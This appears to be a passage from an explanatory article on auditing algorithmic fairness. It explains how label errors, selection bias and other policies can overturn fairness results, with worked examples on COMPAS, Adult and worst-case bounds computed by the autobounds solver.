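Experiments with fictitious applicants also can't measure how many real people a system harms, because researchers choose the mix of ages and skills. If real older applicants mostly apply for jobs where the software works well, the experiment could overstate the harm, and if they mostly apply for jobs where it works poorly, the experiment could understate it. To measure the actual harm, an auditor needs records of real applicants, like those from pymetrics. The method also doesn't suit every kind of software.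 A researcher can write a convincing résumé for a fictitious person, but it is much harder to invent how that person would play pymetrics's games.

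## Fourteen research datasets: how much data error overturns a fairness result

The earlier cases each concern particular systems, and most involve one main fault in the data. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tested audits in general. They used 14 public datasets common in fairness research to train classifiers to treat two groups equally by some measure. They then calculated how unequal the treatment could really be if a small part of the data were wrong.

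### Three faults that often occur together

Two of the faults studied, proxy labels and selection bias, appeared in earlier cases. Selection bias means that the data leave out part of the target population.

The remaining fault arises when an organisation's other policies affect the outcome. A bank may use software to approve loans but set interest rates separately, and a high rate makes default more likely. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay at the standard rate. The bank charges the second group a higher rate, which would cause 10 of its 80 to default. Software that predicts every default correctly rejects 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second. An auditor who uses defaults as the label finds no errors in either group, but the bank's own pricing has led it to refuse 10 people in the second group who would have repaid at the standard rate. To count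 them, the auditor needs a counterfactual outcome, which is whether each person would have repaid at the standard rate.

Fawkes and colleagues report that 69% of the datasets have proxy labels, 85% have selection bias, 85% have influential policies, and every dataset has at least one fault. They say these figures cover 14 datasets, but their appendix lists only 12 that involve a real decision.

| Fault | Number of the 12 datasets | Share of the 12 | Published share |
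|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy labels | 9 | 75% | 69% |
| Selection bias | 11 | 92% | 85% |
| Other policies that affect the outcome | 11 | 92% | 85% |
| At least two faults | 11 | 92% | 92% |
| All three faults | 8 | 67% | 61% |

Most of the published shares match these counts divided by 13, so they slightly understate how common the faults are. The counts record only whether the researchers judged that a fault was present, not how large it was. In one bank's marketing data, for example, the only fault is that some customers didn't answer the phone. The two versions of the COMPAS data count as separate datasets.

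### Finding the worst case with a solver

The method is a sensitivity analysis with three steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what may affect what. For proxy labels, arrows run to the recorded outcome from the true outcome, the person's group and, optionally, the person's other characteristics.
2. Choose a number for the size of the fault, such as the share of labels that are wrong or the share of the population missing from the data.
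3. Let a solver find the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that fit the data, the graph and the chosen number. Then repeat this with larger faults.

The auditor needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and decision. The auditor does not need to see the system's inputs, because the graph represents them as an unobserved common cause.

The solver, autobounds, comes from *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023). It works because each variable has only a few possible values, so people fall into a limited number of types. If a loan can carry a standard or a high interest rate, there are four types of borrower: those who would repay at both rates, at neither, only at the standard rate, or only at the high rate. Nobody knows which type a borrower is, but the data limit how common each type can be. Assumptions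 can narrow these limits. For instance, assuming that a higher rate never helps anyone repay rules out the last type. The fairness measure is then written as a formula that depends on each type's share of the population, and the solver searches within these limits for the shares that make the measure as low or as high as possible.

An ordinary search tries one mix of types after another and keeps the most extreme result. If it stops early, it may miss a more extreme mix and report a range that is too narrow. Autobounds also divides the possible mixes into regions, and in each region it replaces the formula with a simpler, linear one that is never lower. The highest value of the linear formulas is easy to find, and the true maximum can't exceed it. As the solver divides the regions further, the linear formulas fit more closely and this upper limit falls. It finds the lower limit the same way,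 using formulas that are never higher than the original.

Suppose the solver has found mixes that give gaps from −4 to 12 percentage points, and has proved that no mix gives a gap outside −5 to 15. If it stops there, the auditor reports −5 to 15. This range may be wider than necessary, but it includes every possible gap. It is at most 20/16 − 1 = 25% wider than the true range, which limits how much a longer run could narrow it.

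This guarantee covers only the search, so the true gap may lie outside the range if the graph or an assumption is wrong. The method also suits small problems best, because the computation it needs can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, according to *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026).

### Why selection rates are robust and predictive values fragile

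Fawkes and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on each dataset, using three types of model and six measures of fairness. For each measure, they averaged the largest gaps consistent with the data as the assumed faults grew. Equal selection rates were the most robust measure, and predictive parity, which requires a prediction to be right equally often in each group, was the most fragile. The gaps in false positive and false negative rates fell in between, and equalised odds, which takes the larger of those two gaps, was more fragile than either.

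The researchers attribute this ranking to how much each measure depends on outcomes and how complicated that dependence is. For example, in an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 are recorded as having the outcome. The system flags 100 people, including 70 of those 200. Up to 50 labels, or 5%, may be wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Recorded value | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 100/1,000 | 10% | 10% |
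| False positive rate | 30/800 | 3.8% | 0% to 9.4% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged people without the outcome) | 770/900 | 85.6% | 80.0% to 91.1% |
| False negative rate | 130/200 | 65% | 52.4% to 86.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 70/100 | 70% | 20% to 100% |

Wrong labels can't change the selection rate. Their effect on the other measures depends a lot on how many people the rate covers. Fifty wrong labels can lower a rate among 100 flagged people by 50 percentage points, but would change a rate among 900 unflagged people by less than 6.

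In this example, the positive predictive value is the most fragile, followed by the false negative rate and the negative predictive value. Fawkes and colleagues found the same order in seven datasets, including both versions of COMPAS. In five others, including data on German borrowers and law students, negative predictive values and false negative rates tended to be the most fragile. Negative predictive values would be fragile if a system selected nearly everyone, but that wouldn't explain the result for false negative rates. An auditor should therefore calculate the bounds for the data being audited instead of relying on the general ranking.

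Missing people can also distort selection rates. If another 53 people (5% of the population) are missing from the example, the true selection rate could be between 9.5% and 14.5%. The effect on a comparison between groups could be larger if all the missing people belonged to one small group.

Selection rates are robust largely because they don't depend on outcome data. For the same reason, software that chose applicants by coin toss would pass New York City's hiring audit. But error rates aren't necessarily a better test of fairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that when data reflect real-world disparities, equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness, even if the data are representative. If the data are unrepresentative, comparing performance across groups may be invalid unless the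 auditor makes explicit assumptions about how people came to be left out.

### When 5% of labels are wrong and 5% of people are missing

Fawkes and colleagues also combined two faults in Adult, a dataset of US census records that researchers use to predict who has a high income. They trained a classifier to satisfy equalised odds, then allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The upper bound on the gap reached 100 percentage points, the highest possible value.

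Such small faults can matter because they may all fall where they change the result most. Suppose the records for 1,000 people class 204 men and 36 women as high earners, and the system identifies half of each group, so the recorded gap is zero. Suppose also that 50 of the labels are wrong. If 18 of these belong to the women the system identified, it identified none of the 18 women who really are high earners. If the other 32 belong to men it missed, it identified 102 of the 172 men who really are high earners, or 59%. If the data also omit 53 high-earning men whom the system would identify, the figure rises to 155 of 225, or 69%. The true gap could therefore be 69 percentage points.

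In this example, the true gap can't be 100 points. That would require the system to find every high earner of one sex and none of the other, but 120 of the recorded high earners contradict that pattern and only 50 labels are wrong. Adding missing people doesn't remove the contradictions. About a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so the same obstacle should apply to any classifier that finds a moderate share of them. The published maximum may come from an unusual classifier or from a solver that stopped while its upper limit was still too high. An auditor could still conclude little from a recorded gap of zero if the true gap might be 69 points.

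An auditor can't always add the effects of separate faults. Fawkes and colleagues found that the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects for gaps in false positive and false negative rates, but smaller than the sum for predictive parity. One reason is that the positive predictive value can't rise above 100%. In the earlier group of 1,000, wrong labels alone give this value a range of 80 points, and 53 missing people alone give it a range of 35 points, from 46% to 80%. Together they give a range of 87 points, from 13% to 100%.

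Worst-case bounds also don't show whether label bias or underrepresentation does more harm in practice. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested this for training data by varying how biased the labels were and how well the data represented a disadvantaged group. Label bias made the models considerably more unfair than underrepresentation did. Even when label bias was weak, the models were fairer if the training data left out the disadvantaged group altogether. So collecting more data about a group can make models less fair if the labels are biased.

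### How one assumption gives false precision for COMPAS

Fawkes and colleagues checked the solver by repeating the earlier analysis of hidden reoffenders in the COMPAS data, and its bounds matched those that Fogliato's team had derived by hand. Fawkes's team then deleted one arrow from the graph, so that a person's characteristics no longer affected whether the records showed a reoffence. This amounts to the earlier assumption that hidden and recorded reoffenders of the same race have similar scores.

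As before, α is the share of a group who are hidden reoffenders, and p₁₀ and p₁₁ are the shares who are recorded reoffenders with low scores and with flags. Under this assumption, the share who are hidden reoffenders with low scores is α₀ = αp₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₁₁), and the true false negative rate is

FNR* = (p₁₀ + α₀)/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) = p₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₁₁)

The unknown α cancels out, leaving the recorded rate. For white defendants, with α set to 0.12, the range of 36.6% to 60.0% shrinks to a single value, 47.7%.

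The assumption is unrealistic because hidden reoffenders probably have lower scores than recorded ones. Suppose there are 50 frequent and 50 occasional reoffenders. COMPAS flags 80% of the frequent ones and 40% of the occasional ones, so it misses 40 of the 100. Police catch 35 of the frequent reoffenders and 10 of the occasional ones. If COMPAS flags the same share of each group among those caught, it misses 13 of the 45, or 29%. The solver would give a false negative rate of exactly 29%, when the true rate is 40%.

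The solver would give no warning, because it can detect only assumptions that conflict with the data, and this one does not. In a simulation by Duarte and colleagues, the solver found that no possible population fitted both the data and a mistaken assumption. A standard method gave no warning and estimated an effect of −0.74, about twice the true −0.36.

Fawkes and colleagues also tried the opposite assumption about police errors, that the records include every reoffender but wrongly include some other people. With the same arrow deleted, the data then determine the false positive rate instead of the false negative rate. They advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others later, to see which ones produce the result.

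### Are worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

A critic could object that the worst cases are too unlikely to matter. In the Adult-like example, 18 of the 50 wrong labels would have to belong to exactly the 18 women the system had found. If auditors took such cases seriously, nearly every audit would look useless, and a company could dismiss any finding of discrimination by saying that 5% of the labels might be wrong.

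Fawkes and colleagues accept that their upper bounds describe the worst case, and respond that auditors must add assumptions that suit the situation. Duarte and colleagues add that a single figure based on faulty assumptions isn't informative either. The usual audit assumes error-free data, which is also improbable.

Added assumptions can greatly narrow the bounds. In the group of 1,000, the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 20% to 100% because all 50 wrong labels might belong to flagged people. If the auditor assumes that at most 10 of the 100 flagged people have wrong labels, the range shrinks to 60–80%. The auditor then has to defend that limit, for example by investigating a random sample of flagged people. A company that wants to dismiss an audit should likewise have to explain why the errors would be distributed as its argument assumes.

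Some evidence suggests that the true value tends to lie well inside the bounds. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) estimated fairness by combining separate datasets, none of which held all the necessary information. The bounds always contained the true value, and the average of the possible values was close to it. But the study used few variables and one fairness measure, and it dealt with incomplete data rather than biased labels. Biased labels may all push the result in the same direction, which would make the average wrong too.

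Auditors can also use data to bound the worst case. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) bound a model's average error in a target population when the auditor has detailed population data on only some of the factors that determine who enters the sample. They criticise methods that need arbitrary limits, because the resulting bounds can be too loose.

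Suppose a hospital's model is wrong on 5% of simple cases and 20% of complex ones. In one age group, 20% of patients are complex cases, so the model is wrong on 8% of patients in that group. Complex cases make up 10% of the group's employed patients and 40% of its unemployed ones. The auditor knows how many people of that age are in the target population but not how many of them are unemployed. The method takes the highest share of each kind of case among employed or unemployed patients, 40% for complex and 90% for simple, which gives an upper bound of 0.4 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%. The bound is cautious because these shares add up to more than 100%. Even if everyone in the group were unemployed, the error rate would be 11%.

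The researchers tested the method by simulating selection bias in the records of 255,612 participants in a US health research programme. The bound held in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the next best method. It can fail if the sample is small, if selection is very strong, or if selection depends on factors the auditor has not identified. The bound also applies only to the model's overall error, not to the gap between groups.

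*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) calculates the largest gap between groups in any population within a chosen distance of the data, where distance is how far people's characteristics would have to change. But it assumes that every label and group membership is correct, so its guarantee covers changes in the population but not label errors.

Researchers can also bound measures of counterfactual fairness, which concern whether a person's score would differ if their race, age or sex were different. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this with COMPAS data.

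*Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) improves Autobounds by cutting the part of its ranges that comes from chance error to between about a quarter and a seventh of its former width. It also adds tools that show which assumptions matter most, and applies them to published studies. One study had concluded that voting is habit-forming, based on an experiment that encouraged people to vote. Its data do not support this conclusion if the encouragement had even a slight direct effect on later voting. In a study of racial bias in police use of force, the conclusions depended mainly on an assumption about bias in whom officers stop. Better evidence about stops would therefore do more to settle that question than better evidence about how force varies between types of encounter.
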